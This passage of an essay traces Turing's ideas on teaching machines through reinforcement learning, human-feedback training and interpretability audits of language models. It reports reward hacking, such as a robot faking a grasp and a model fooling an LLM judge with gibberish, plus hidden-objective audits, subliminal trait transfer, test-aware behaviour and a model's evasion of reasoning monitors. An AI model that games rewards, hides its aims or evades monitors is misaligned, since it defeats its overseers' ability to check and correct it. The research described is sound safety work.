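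Sophie is a simulated robot that has to bake a cake with flour, eggs, a spoon, a bowl and a tray. The kitchen can be in about 10,000 states. Sophie learns by a standard reinforcement learning method, estimating how much reward each action in each state will eventually lead to. In the first experiment, 18 people trained the robot using a computer mouse. They could give any reward between +1 and −1, either for the situation as a whole or for a particular object. Under the instructions, they could send feedback but could not tell Sophie what to do.

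Many of them tried to tell her what to do anyway. Fifteen of the eighteen rewarded the bowl or the tray while it sat empty on the shelf, although Sophie had done nothing with it that deserved praise. They evidently meant "pick that up". Sophie's learning rule treated the reward as praise for her last action, so if she had just turned away from the flour, she became more likely to do so again.

People also gave mostly positive rewards, about 70 per cent on average, even early on, when Sophie was making most of her mistakes. Thomaz and Breazeal suggest that some were trying to encourage her. Teaching this way would have permanently harmed Turing's P-type machine.

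Thomaz and Breazeal then gave people a separate way to direct Sophie's attention to an object before she acted. An experienced user trained her with and without this guidance, which roughly halved the number of attempts she needed. Guidance works much like Turing's unemotional channel, and pointing at one of five objects can convey log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits, more than a yes or no. In another version, Sophie responded to punishment by trying to undo her last action. This also reduced her failures, apparently because her teachers had wanted her to reverse the action as well as avoid repeating it.

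A different misunderstanding can arise even when the teacher waits for the action before rewarding it. Ho, Cushman, Littman and colleagues examined it in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019). In one of their tasks, people taught a cartoon dog to walk to a house by a garden path without trampling the flowers, and rewarded or punished each step. A teacher might give the dog 1 point for each step towards the house and take away half a point for each step back. The dog then gains half a point each time it steps back and forward again. If it tries to collect as many points as possible, it will keep doing this and never go into the house.

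To avoid this, the teacher has to make sure that the pupil gains no net reward by leaving a place and coming back to it. In three sets of experiments, Ho and colleagues found that people were strongly inclined to give feedback that breaks this rule. The feedback makes sense if the teacher means "yes, this is the way" and expects the pupil to work out what he wants. A pupil who understood it that way would not go back to hear it again. Experts make the same mistake when they program rewards. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles.

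These results come from adults teaching simple characters on a screen, and people may behave differently with a real dog or over a long education. But the results undermine any scheme in which the machine treats rewards only as reinforcement, including Turing's 1950 rule. Such a machine may follow its rule perfectly and still learn something its teacher didn't intend. Turing separated the teacher's emotional signals from unemotional ones, but the people in these experiments used the same reward to give orders, encouragement and corrections.

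One remedy is to change how the machine interprets the signal. In 2009 Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced TAMER, in which the machine learns to predict how much its teacher will approve of each action and takes the one with the highest predicted approval. It doesn't add up future rewards, so it gains nothing by walking back and forth on the garden path. People taught it to play the computer game Tetris passably within a few games. However, a machine that only follows its teacher's approval can't find a better strategy than the teacher can recognise, so it will have trouble outgrowing its teacher, as Turing had hoped machines would.

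## Language models set against Turing's scheme, 2017–2026

TAMER learned to predict its teacher's approval, and developers of language models now use the same idea on a much larger scale. A language model is a program that predicts how a piece of text will continue, and chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one. The model learns from approval late in its training, after it has acquired most of its knowledge from text that nobody wrote to teach it.

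### Four stages of training

The first stage is pretraining. The model is a network of simple units whose connections have adjustable strengths, called weights. A large model has many billions of weights, which start as random numbers, but the program that defines the network may take only a few hundred lines. Engineers cut a collection of text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the network gives every possible next token a probability. If the text reads "The boy stood on the burning deck" and the network gives "deck" a probability of one quarter, its error is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The training program then changes each weight slightly in the direction that would have made "deck" more likely. Leading models train on tens of trillions of tokens, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from the American AI company Thinking Machines.

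The result is a base model, which can only continue text. If someone types a question, the model may add three more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy compared base models to autocomplete in an October 2025 podcast interview (Patel, *Andrej Karpathy*).

Developers then train the model on good answers that people have written to a range of requests. The model learns to predict these answers by the same rule as before. Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years, said the company's InstructGPT had astonished him because a little of this training turned an autocomplete program into an assistant and left its knowledge intact.

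In the next stage, the model learns from human feedback. People compare pairs of its answers, a second network learns to predict which they will prefer, and the training program adjusts the model so that its answers score well with that network. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers use people's choices because nobody can write down exactly what makes an answer good.

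Some tasks need no human judge because a program can check the answer to a sum or run code against tests. Developers let the model attempt these tasks many times and reinforce the attempts that succeed. They vary the order of these later training stages and often mix them.

| Stage | What the model learns from | Nearest part of Turing's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | Nothing yet | The child's initial state |
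| Pretraining | Text that people wrote for each other | Experience other than education |
| Instruction examples | Answers that people wrote for it | Education by example |
| Human feedback | People's choices between its answers | Reward and punishment by a teacher |
| Checkable tasks | Marks from a program | Reward and punishment by the programmed teacher of 1948 |

The untrained network fits Turing's scheme well. It has "rather little mechanism", as he hoped, and its random weights resemble the unorganised machine of 1948. Researchers also choose its design by trial and error, as he proposed to do with child machines. To avoid training every candidate at full size, they train small versions first and use them to estimate how a large one would perform.

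Pretraining fits Turing's scheme worst. It corresponds to the experience outside education that Turing left out of his plan, yet a language model gets most of its knowledge this way. Engineers select and filter the text, but it was written for people, and no teacher arranged it so that the easy material came first. The model may be trained on a tax guide, a sonnet and an argument about football in any order.

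The stages also come in a different order than Turing planned. His teacher would first use rewards to make an ignorant machine obedient, then teach it by giving it orders. A language model acquires a great deal of knowledge before anyone trains it to follow instructions.

Once a language model follows instructions, its users have something close to Turing's unemotional channel, because they can tell it in English what to do without using rewards. But an instruction in a conversation normally does not change the model's weights, so its effect ends with the conversation unless another program saves the text. Turing's homework machine would have kept the teacher's words in its store. Karpathy compared the text in a model's context window to working memory, and what the model learned in training to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago.

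### Nine hundred comparisons for a backflip

Learning from human feedback took its present form in work on games and simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to teach tasks that people can recognise but can't easily specify, such as a backflip by a one-legged simulated robot.

1. The robot moves about, at first at random.
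2. A person watches two clips of its movements, each one or two seconds long, and picks the one that looks more like a backflip.
3. A second network, the reward model, learns to score the robot's behaviour so that the clips people prefer get higher totals.
4. The robot practises to get the highest scores it can from the reward model, and the person compares new clips.

If the two clips have total rewards a and b, the reward model predicts that the person will choose the first with probability eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ). If the first clip's total is two points higher, that probability is 88 per cent. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random a tenth of the time, which caps the predicted probability at 95 per cent and limits the effect of a careless answer.

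In *Learning from human preferences* (2017), OpenAI describes a robot that learned to do one backflip after another from about 900 comparisons, which OpenAI counts as 900 bits of feedback. The comparisons took a person less than an hour, while the robot practised for about 70 simulated hours. The researchers also spent two hours writing a formula to reward backflips, but the robot they trained with it flipped less elegantly.

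By Turing's limit, 900 choices between two clips can convey at most 900 bits, fewer than a child who knows English would need to learn "Casabianca". The true limit is a little higher because the person could also call two clips equally good. The robot could learn a backflip from so few choices because most of what it had to learn was how its own body moves, which it found out by practising. The reward model further reduced the number of choices needed by applying each one to similar movements, much as Turing's "indexes of experiences" would have done. Neither the practice nor the reward model added information about the goal beyond what the person had conveyed.

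The teacher also had to keep teaching throughout training. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start, these covered only a beginner's play. A program trained this way on the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and repeated the same rally endlessly.

A pupil trained on approval can also learn to seem to do a task without doing it. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to hold it. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that helped the human teachers judge depth.

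Similar things happened when OpenAI moved to text. *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reports that OpenAI used 60,000 human judgements to teach a model to summarise. The judges, told to look for accuracy, liked sentences copied whole from the original, so the model learned to copy. *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, a later OpenAI paper, reports that judges tended to prefer longer summaries and that the models wrote up to the permitted length. Even so, a model with 1.3 billion weights trained on human feedback outperformed one with 12 billion trained only on examples.

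Christiano and colleagues cite TAMER but not Turing. Their method resembles Turing's schoolmaster with two keys, but they came to it through later research on reinforcement learning.

### One bit per attempt

Turing's limit reappears almost unchanged in a 2025 argument about checkable tasks. Most developers train models on these tasks with policy-gradient methods, which raise the probability of whatever led to a good result. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a problem and gets four right. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above the average and each failure is 0.25 below it. The training program multiplies its adjustment for every token in an attempt by the same number, the attempt's difference from the average, whether the attempt has fifty tokens or fifty thousand. If all 16 attempts succeed, or all fail, the differences are zero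 and the model learns nothing from them.

Thinking Machines conclude that one attempt conveys about one bit, however long it is. In pretraining, each token provides a separate correction, so an attempt of a few thousand tokens conveys roughly a thousand times less information than text of the same length. In one of their experiments, a model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems, which gives about 320,000 bits. They apply the same count to R1-Zero, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained to reason by reinforcement learning alone after pretraining. R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts, so by this count everything it learned from the rewards would fit into 670 kilobytes.

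They also tested the idea that a model should need very few adjustable numbers to learn from rewards, since rewards convey so little information. They froze a network with 8 billion weights and attached a small correction to each of its tables of weights, a technique known as LoRA. A table of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 17 million entries, but the smallest correction is the product of one column and one row, with only 8,192 numbers to adjust. Across the whole network, the smallest corrections came to 3 million numbers. In reinforcement learning on mathematics, they did as well as retraining all 8 billion weights. In ordinary training on large sets of examples, small corrections fell behind as they ran out of capacity.

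This is good evidence that reinforcement learning needs little storage capacity, but it does not establish the figure of one bit per attempt. Three million numbers of 16 bits each could hold 48 million bits, 150 times what the argument allows for, so the experiment would probably have had the same result if each attempt had conveyed ten bits. The reasoning behind the limit is stronger evidence than the experiment, but the limit applies to the average mark, and a rare success conveys more. If a model solves a problem once in a million attempts, that success conveys about 20 bits, but it comes only after about a million failures.

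Karpathy complained to Patel that this kind of training amounts to "sucking supervision through a straw". He also objected that the training program applies this limited feedback to everything the model did. If three attempts in a hundred reach the right answer, the program reinforces every step in those three, including the mistakes. A person who had solved the problem would review the work and decide which parts had been worth doing. Karpathy called the procedure "terrible", but added that the earlier method, imitation, was much worse.

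Michie's matchboxes had the same fault but still learned, because the fault's effects averaged out over many games. This also works for language models, but it takes a great many attempts.

The obvious remedy is to mark each step. Karpathy said that it is hard to award partial credit automatically, so laboratories have tried using a second language model as the judge. He described a model learning mathematics that suddenly began to get perfect marks. Its solutions started sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", a string that had not appeared in the judge's training and that the judge rated as certainly correct. Developers can train the judge to reject that string, but he expected the model to find others. Turing's "inspector of schools" might have found this kind of fault.

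*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) calls it puzzling that reinforcement learning works so well when rewards carry so little information, and describes the common view that it only brings out behaviour the base model already has. A project of Karpathy's suggests that a few rewards can pick out a good strategy, provided that the model already has it. In OpenAI's early years, he tried to train a program to use web pages with a keyboard and mouse. It pressed keys almost at random and hardly ever earned a reward, so it had almost nothing to learn from. Developers now get much better results on the same task because they start from a language model that already makes sensible attempts.

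This is close to Turing's "snowball effect", except that he expected the early lessons to come from the teacher, and here they come from the web.

### Corrections in words

A teacher who writes "you looked up the wrong person" tells a pupil far more than one who only marks the answer wrong. In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan, Soylu and colleagues (2025) measured how much a program can gain from such comments. Their method improves the model's written instructions without changing its weights.

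The model attempts a few tasks, and an evaluator returns a score and some text, such as an error message or a list of the documents the model failed to find. A language model reads the record of the attempts and the comments, works out what went wrong and rewrites the instructions. If the new version does better on those tasks, the program keeps it as a candidate for further changes. It also keeps several candidates that excel at different tasks, so that one early success does not displace the rest.

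Agrawal and colleagues compared rewriting a model's instructions with reinforcement learning from scores alone. They used a model with 8 billion weights and four kinds of task, and gave reinforcement learning 24,000 attempts at each. The average score was 49 per cent before training, 51 per cent after reinforcement learning and 61 per cent with the rewritten instructions, which needed up to 35 times fewer attempts. The largest gain over reinforcement learning was on questions that require facts from more than one article, where the score was 62 per cent with rewritten instructions and 43 per cent with reinforcement learning. In a later version of the paper, with six tasks, the average advantage was six points instead of ten.

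Part of this advantage comes from giving one pupil more information than the other, as one would expect from Turing's argument. The method also requires a model that can already understand criticism and follow instructions, so it could not replace the earlier stages. The model can learn only what fits in about a page of text.

It comes close to two of Turing's suggestions. The instructions are sentences the machine obeys, as in the homework machine, and the machine can now revise them. The revisions resemble the directed mutations Turing proposed in 1950, except that a language model, rather than the experimenter, traces each weakness to its cause.

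### A child's share of words

Turing guessed that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a child. Measured in words, his guess was too low by a factor of about a hundred thousand. Researchers who study language learning usually assume that a child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Patel said in his interview with Karpathy that Meta trained its Llama 3 models on 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words at three quarters of a word per token.

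But Turing was guessing about the teacher's work, and the deliberate teaching of a language model can take much less time than he expected. If each of the 60,000 judgements of summaries used to train an early OpenAI model took a minute, they came to 1,000 hours, or half a working year. Turing's tutor would have needed about twenty years. A current chatbot gets far more teaching than that model did, but the people who teach it add only a little to what it has read.

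Writers whose text was used for training did most of the work, without knowing it. Writing 11 trillion words at a thousand words an hour takes more than five million working years, whereas sixty programmers working for fifty years would have put in three thousand. The method was practicable only because the developers did not have to pay for that writing or wait for it. Turing did not consider that a machine might learn from an existing library, although he used the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to measure storage.

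Copying could also spread the cost of one education over any number of machines. In Patel's September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, Sutton remarks that every child has to learn about the world afresh, while a digital mind could do it once and pass the result on.

The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly contest that began in 2023, tests how much a model can learn from roughly as many words as a child encounters. Entrants train on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category, including a lot of transcribed speech and children's books. Many of the tests present two sentences, such as "The dogs in the garden bark" and "The dogs in the garden barks", and check whether the model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical one.

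In the first year, Warstadt, Mueller, Choshen and colleagues reported that the best entries scored higher on the contest's tests than models trained on trillions of words. This is strong evidence that a network doesn't need trillions of words to learn grammar. It doesn't show that a model trained on 100 million words could explain a tax form or write a program, since 100 million words contain far fewer facts than trillions do. Unlike any child, some of the models also went through the same text hundreds of times.

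Hu, Mueller, Ross and colleagues (2024) found that the second contest's winner combined two ways of learning from text. It predicted the next word, as chatbots do, and also filled in missing words using the text on both sides. They also found that entrants' results were strongly related to how much computation they used. Limiting entrants to a child-sized amount of text had therefore not kept their training to a child's scale, and from 2025 the organisers also limited them to ten passes through the text.

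The 2025 contest also added a class in which the pupil may interact with a teacher, usually a larger language model. In *Once Upon a Time*, a study for that year's BabyLM workshop, Martins, Bashir, Khalid and Beinborn had a small model write stories, which a teacher model marked for readability, coherence and creativity. A million words of this practice improved its storytelling as much as 410 million words of ordinary pretraining. The result concerns only one skill, and the pupil had already learned some English from text. The teacher had also been trained on far more text than any child reads, so the experiment reduced only the pupil's training text.

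BabyLM gives Turing's guess more support than the large chatbots do. A simple network can learn the grammar of a language from about as many words as a child hears. But a child also sees, touches and asks questions, and nobody has yet trained a machine to an adult's level of general knowledge on so little text.

### Sutton and Karpathy on learning from experience

Richard Sutton argued for general methods and growing computing power in *The Bitter Lesson*. Many people who build language models regard these models as proof that he was right, but Sutton disagreed in his interview with Patel. He said that language models learn from examples of what people did, whereas animals learn by doing things and seeing what happens.

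Sutton accepted that a language model can predict what a person would say, but not that this amounts to predicting what will happen. He argued that the model has no goal, because predicting the next token changes nothing in the world, and that without a goal no answer is better than another. He also said that the model does not change when something unexpected happens in a conversation. He thought that infants wave their arms and move their eyes without examples to copy, and that school comes much later and is an exception. "Squirrels don't go to school", he said, and he believed that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

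Patel replied that pretraining gives a model a reasonable way to approach problems, so that it succeeds often enough to learn from experience. Models trained this way had solved problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and he thought they clearly had the goal of getting them right. Sutton agreed that a model could have a goal in mathematics, but said that mathematics is calculation, while the consequences of actions in the world have to be learned by acting. He expected systems built on human knowledge to eventually lose to systems that learn from experience, as had happened before.

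Patel also asked whether rewards carry too little information to account for everything a person picks up in a new job. Sutton answered, "We don't just learn from the reward." An animal also learns from everything it senses, by predicting what will follow from its actions and checking whether it does. Turing's limit covers only rewards and punishments, so it doesn't rule out this kind of learning.

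Karpathy (2025), in *Animals vs Ghosts*, agreed with Sutton that animals do not learn from labelled examples. He also accepted that language models depend on human work at every stage, from the text they read to the tasks engineers choose for them. But he doubted that animals start with as little as Sutton's argument requires. A newborn zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes. It could not do this if it had to begin with random muscle movements, so evolution must have supplied most of the skill. Engineers can't rerun evolution, but they can pretrain models on text from the web, which Karpathy called "our crappy evolution". He described language models as less like animals than like ghosts, imperfect copies of what people have written down. He thought further training might make them more like animals, or that they might stay permanently different and still be useful.

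The zebra example shows that Sutton's animals don't start from nothing, but not that reading the web is a good substitute for evolution. When Karpathy repeated the comparison in October, Patel objected that the genome is far too small to hold the strength of every connection in a brain. Evolution seems to supply mainly a way of learning, while pretraining supplies a great deal of knowledge. Karpathy conceded some of this. He said that pretraining both gives the model facts and builds general procedures for solving problems, and that models might do better with fewer facts.

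Sutton's strongest point is about change. A model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so they retain nothing from that use. Karpathy told Patel that models lacked continual learning. Developers partly make up for this by having models keep written notes, a shallow kind of memory. Sutton's claim that language models have no goals applies best to base models. It applies much less to a model that has been reinforced for correct answers over millions of attempts, even if someone else chose the questions.

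Sutton has since founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they want to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. No such agent has yet matched language models at using language, so the dispute about the best starting point remains open.

### Turing as a witness for both sides

Sutton told Patel that we want, "to quote Alan Turing", a machine that can learn from experience, which by Sutton's own definition means the things that actually happen in one's life. Turing used the phrase in his 1947 lecture, where he also wanted the machine to be taught, through contact with human beings and training like a mathematician's.

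Karpathy wrote that Sutton's view evokes Turing's "child machine", which he described as a system that learns by interacting dynamically with the world. That description fits Sutton better than Turing. Turing had rejected a roaming robot in 1948, and his child machine of 1950 was to learn mostly from a teacher. Sutton, by contrast, told Patel that schooling should not be the basis of a theory of learning.

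Each side agrees with part of Turing's scheme. Sutton shares Turing's preference for a simple initial state and his hope that the machine will surpass its teachers. Turing was closer to Patel on the importance of other people. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's example of seal hunting in the Arctic, a procedure no one could work out alone, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton agreed, but called this a small addition to trial and error. Turing's "cultural search" of 1948 gave other people a much larger part. A language model absorbs other people's techniques from the written record, without any contact with the people who wrote it.

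The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM, 2025) gave the 2024 Turing Award to Sutton and his former supervisor Andrew Barto for developing the foundations of reinforcement learning. Its announcement credits Turing's 1950 paper with proposing "an approach to machine learning based on rewards and punishments" and mentions his first experiments. It also quotes Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, as saying that reinforcement learning "directly answers Turing's challenge" of 1947.

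Temporal difference learning, one of Barto and Sutton's main contributions, addresses a problem Turing left open: how to learn when the reward comes late. The learner keeps an estimate of how well things are going. In chess, taking a piece raises the estimate, and the rise reinforces the move at once, before the game ends. Samuel's draughts program had corrected its scores in a similar way in the 1950s, but Barto and Sutton turned the idea into a general theory.

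Neither Andrew Barto nor Richard Sutton seems to have got the idea of learning from reward from Turing. ACM says that observations from psychology motivated them. In *A Rewarding Line of Work*, published in Communications of the ACM, Sutton recalls searching the library at Stanford in the 1970s and finding mostly work on learning from examples, although he knew from psychology that animals "do things to get rewards". Reinforcement learning therefore more likely descends from the work of Thorndike and Skinner than from Turing's child machine.

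ACM's announcement describes Turing's proposal accurately, but it leaves out his view that rewards and punishments could be only part of teaching and that the machine would also need "unemotional" channels of communication. It lists ChatGPT among the achievements of reinforcement learning and explains that ChatGPT was trained in two phases, with human feedback in the second. ChatGPT got most of its knowledge in the first phase, which used no rewards.

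## What today's trainers can see inside their models

A company that trains a language model has all of its weights. Its engineers can copy the model, stop it mid-sentence, change a number and run it again, and no teacher can do any of this with a child. But Turing's 1950 remark that the teacher will often be largely ignorant of what is going on inside the machine still applies to these engineers.

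### Why having the weights is not enough

Llama 3.3, an open model from the American company Meta, has 70 billion weights. Reading them at one per second would take about 2,200 years and reveal little. Unlike an entry in the table of Turing's P-type machine, such as "from situation 3, go to situation 1", a single weight has no meaning of its own. What a model has learned about chocolate, for example, is spread across a great many weights, each of which is also used for other subjects.

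The model's activations are no easier to read than its weights. Activations are the intermediate results the model computes as it runs, and each token of the text produces a list of thousands of these unlabeled numbers at every layer. Engineers can run the model to find out what it will write next, but the numbers do not give them a short account of why, or of what it would write in a situation they have not tried. Interpretability researchers try to provide such an account by working out what the weights and activations represent.

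One of their tools, the sparse autoencoder, is a second network that learns to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few patterns from a large stock. Researchers name a pattern, such as "the Golden Gate Bridge", by looking at the texts in which it is active. These names are guesses, and some patterns are active in texts about several unrelated subjects.

### A hidden aim and four teams

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tested whether investigators could find an aim that a model had learned to conceal. The model's aim was to get high scores from the reward models used in training, whether or not its answers suited the user. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, the researchers invented 52 biases for the reward models, such as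 scoring recipes higher if they included chocolate, even where it did not belong.

The researchers first trained a version of Claude on made-up documents describing the biases. Then they trained it to write answers that exploited those biases and to conceal this when asked. Four teams investigated the finished model without knowing its aim. Three could examine the weights and a sample of the training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and failed despite extensive efforts.

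United Nations University's *The Looming Threat of AI Misalignment and Hidden Objectives* explains how sparse autoencoders helped auditors find patterns in the activations connected with the model's odd behaviour. These patterns led them to the made-up documents in the training data. In some cases an ordinary search of the data by meaning missed the documents, but in others it worked as well. Marks also told VentureBeat about a method that doesn't require looking inside the model. The model had learned to hide its aim when writing as the assistant, but it sometimes revealed the aim when the auditors had it write the user's next message.

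The three successful teams had some of the knowledge that Turing divided between his schoolmaster and his mechanic. The fourth team knew neither the lessons nor the machinery. It therefore knew less than the schoolmaster, and its failure does not show that he would have failed too. If he had kept copies of his lessons, he might have found the strange documents by searching them. Each team had either both the weights and the data or neither, so we cannot tell from the result how much access to the weights contributed.

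### Later audits

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training with Llama 3.3. They left a few biases out of the second stage, and the model came to exploit those more often too, so it had learned something more general than a list of habits. After the training in concealment, the model almost never revealed its aim, even when they had it write the user's message. But they used a sparse autoencoder to find one pattern that was active when the model recommended films, encouraged people to vote or wrote needless decimal points, and also when it read the made-up documents. They already knew the aim, and were unsure whether the pattern would have led an auditor to it.

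*Diff Mining* (2026) compared the same Llama model with the version from before the training. It ran both versions on the same ordinary text, and a program picked out the words that the later version scored higher than the earlier one did. These included words connected with at least a third of the 52 biases. Spanish text, for instance, brought out colour words, because one of the invented biases favoured Spanish answers that mention a colour. Trainers can therefore use a saved earlier state to find out what the training changed, whereas Turing's mechanic could use one only to have lessons repeated.

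All the evidence above comes from one invented aim. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models by planting each of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, in four different ways. An AI agent investigated each model and then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. With ordinary conversation alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5 per cent of runs. The agent did best when another model wrote many varied openings for the investigated model to continue, which raised the figure to 58 per cent.

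Tools that read or alter the activations helped much less. They helped most with models that had learned the behaviour from documents and had weaker training in concealment, where they raised the average from 40 to 47 per cent. They made almost no difference for models that had learned the behaviour from examples. The agent often made poor use of the evidence the tools gave it, so skilled people might do better. Even so, these results make it harder to credit the success of 2025 to looking inside the models.

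### What a student learns from numbers

The auditors of 2025 could find the lesson in the training data because somebody had written it there in plain English. In *Subliminal Learning*, published the same year, Cloud and colleagues described a lesson that nobody could find by reading. A typical experiment goes like this:

1. The experimenter instructs a "teacher" model to love cats, then asks it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
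2. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except numbers.
3. A "student", which starts as a copy of the same model, trains on 10,000 of the remaining answers. It never receives the instruction about cats.
4. The experimenter asks the student about its favourite animal, and it names cats more often than it did before.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated this in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* with Qwen 2.5, an open model with 7 billion weights. The model mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers to such questions before training, and in as many as 50.4 per cent after training on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves.

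The instruction apparently makes the teacher choose some numbers slightly more often than it otherwise would, but the numbers contain no message to decode. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) tested this in small models by replacing the teacher's numbers with random draws that preserved how often the teacher began with each number. The students still acquired 40 to 92 per cent as much of the trait as they did from the original numbers. Turing's arithmetic makes this less surprising, since picking out one animal from a thousand takes only about ten bits, and thousands of number lists can easily carry that much information.

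According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), the effect is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same original model. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites a partial explanation by Blank and colleagues, in which the teacher's instruction works roughly like adding a fixed list of numbers to its activations. A student that learns to imitate the teacher's output then learns to add a similar list. In a network that started from different random weights, the same list would presumably mean something else or nothing.

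Turing expected a good pupil to go beyond its lessons on its own. In these experiments the extra learning comes from the teacher, which was not told to pass it on, and a person who checked every line of the lessons would see only numbers. So a trainer cannot assume that a pupil learns only what its teacher is meant to teach, or that reading the lessons will reveal the rest. Testing for the expected trait may not be enough either, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that pupils sometimes acquire a related trait instead.

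Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. It disappeared when they retrained all of the student's weights instead of adding small LoRA corrections. It also nearly disappeared when they changed the standard message that opens each conversation. Without that message, the student mentioned wolves in 13 per cent of its answers, down from half.

This objection is strong for the open models they tested. But Cloud and colleagues got reliable results with OpenAI's models, and OpenAI does not disclose how it retrains them for customers. *Beyond Owls* (2026) also transmitted more complex tendencies through numbers, though its students remained weaker than their teachers and it too used LoRA.

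A student model's weights can reveal traits that are not visible in its training data. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* used only the changes in the student's weights to identify the traits it had acquired.

### Turning activations into words

Anthropic published two methods in 2026 for turning activations into words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one network to describe a list of activations in English and another to rebuild the list from the description (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). A good reconstruction shows that the description preserved information about the list, but some details in the description may still be false. The news blog ClawdBytes reports that the descriptions sometimes include things that were never in the conversation (*We can now read what Claude is thinking*, 2026). It also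 reports that an AI auditor found a planted aim in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts with this tool, and in less than 3 per cent without it.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses a more direct measurement, the Jacobian lens. For each layer, the researchers calculate how a tiny change in the activations would alter the score of every word the model might write, now or later in the text. They average this over a thousand texts. They can then rank the words that any list of activations makes more likely, including words the model never writes. In a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models, the ranking included "reward" and "bias". In another, trained to write malicious code, it included "secretly" and "trick".

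During some safety tests, the words were "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers suppressed the corresponding activations, they sometimes saw harmful behaviour that the tests had not shown. TechRadar's *Anthropic detects 'strategic manipulation' features in Claude Mythos* reports that researchers found unspoken signs of this kind in 7.6 per cent of interactions with that model. A model may therefore behave well in a test partly because it looks like a test, which weakens any prediction based on tests.

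In its basic form, the lens covers only concepts that fit in a single token, and its output for roughly the first third of the layers is mostly noise. According to Anthropic, most of a model's processing, including grammar and the recall of simple facts, happens outside the part that the lens picks up. A trainer who sees "trick" in the ranking therefore has a reason to investigate, but learns very little from its absence.

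### Written reasoning and GPT-6 Astra

Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This "chain of thought" is much easier to read than a model's internal workings, and developers use other models to check it for signs of misbehaviour. But the model generates it like any other text and may leave out things that affected the answer, so it is not the record of past states that Turing in 1951 wanted his machine to keep. Several OpenAI researchers put their names to a 2025 paper that called the chain of thought valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*.

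OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) warns that Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and better able to control what it writes there. When testers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found no evidence of reasoning concealed within ordinary text, and it stresses that its findings come largely from tests that included such instructions. But the decrease in incriminating information also appears in OpenAI's standard evaluations, according to a passage of the system card quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*.

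OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of its own programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. If some of those flags depend on reading the reasoning, part of the drop may come from misbehaviour that the monitors no longer catch. OpenAI's monitoring also covers the model's actions, so this probably does not explain the whole drop. OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to audit models without relying on the chain of thought.

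OpenAI's Astra uses "looped" transformers, which pass activations through the same layers several times and so do more computation before writing a word, according to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026). Safety experts told Fortune they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard.

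### Whether partial prediction is enough

Turing's reply to Lovelace's objection required only that a teacher could partly predict his pupil, and an occasional surprise does no harm in the imitation game. But a trainer who wants people to rely on a model has to know that its surprises will be harmless.

Partial prediction is arguably enough even for this. Employers trust people on their record, without examining their brains, and give new staff limited powers at first. Trainers can do more than employers, because they can test copies of one model in thousands of situations and watch what the model does once people are using it. They also only have to rule out certain kinds of behaviour, not predict every sentence.

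Serious faults are hard to rule out by testing. Suppose a model completes 54,000 tasks without one. By a standard statistical rule, the trainer can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 3 in 54,000, or 1 in 18,000. A model that handles a million tasks a day could still commit about 55 serious faults daily. This estimate also assumes that real tasks resemble the tests and that the model behaves the same way in both, which the results with "fake" and "fictional" put in doubt.

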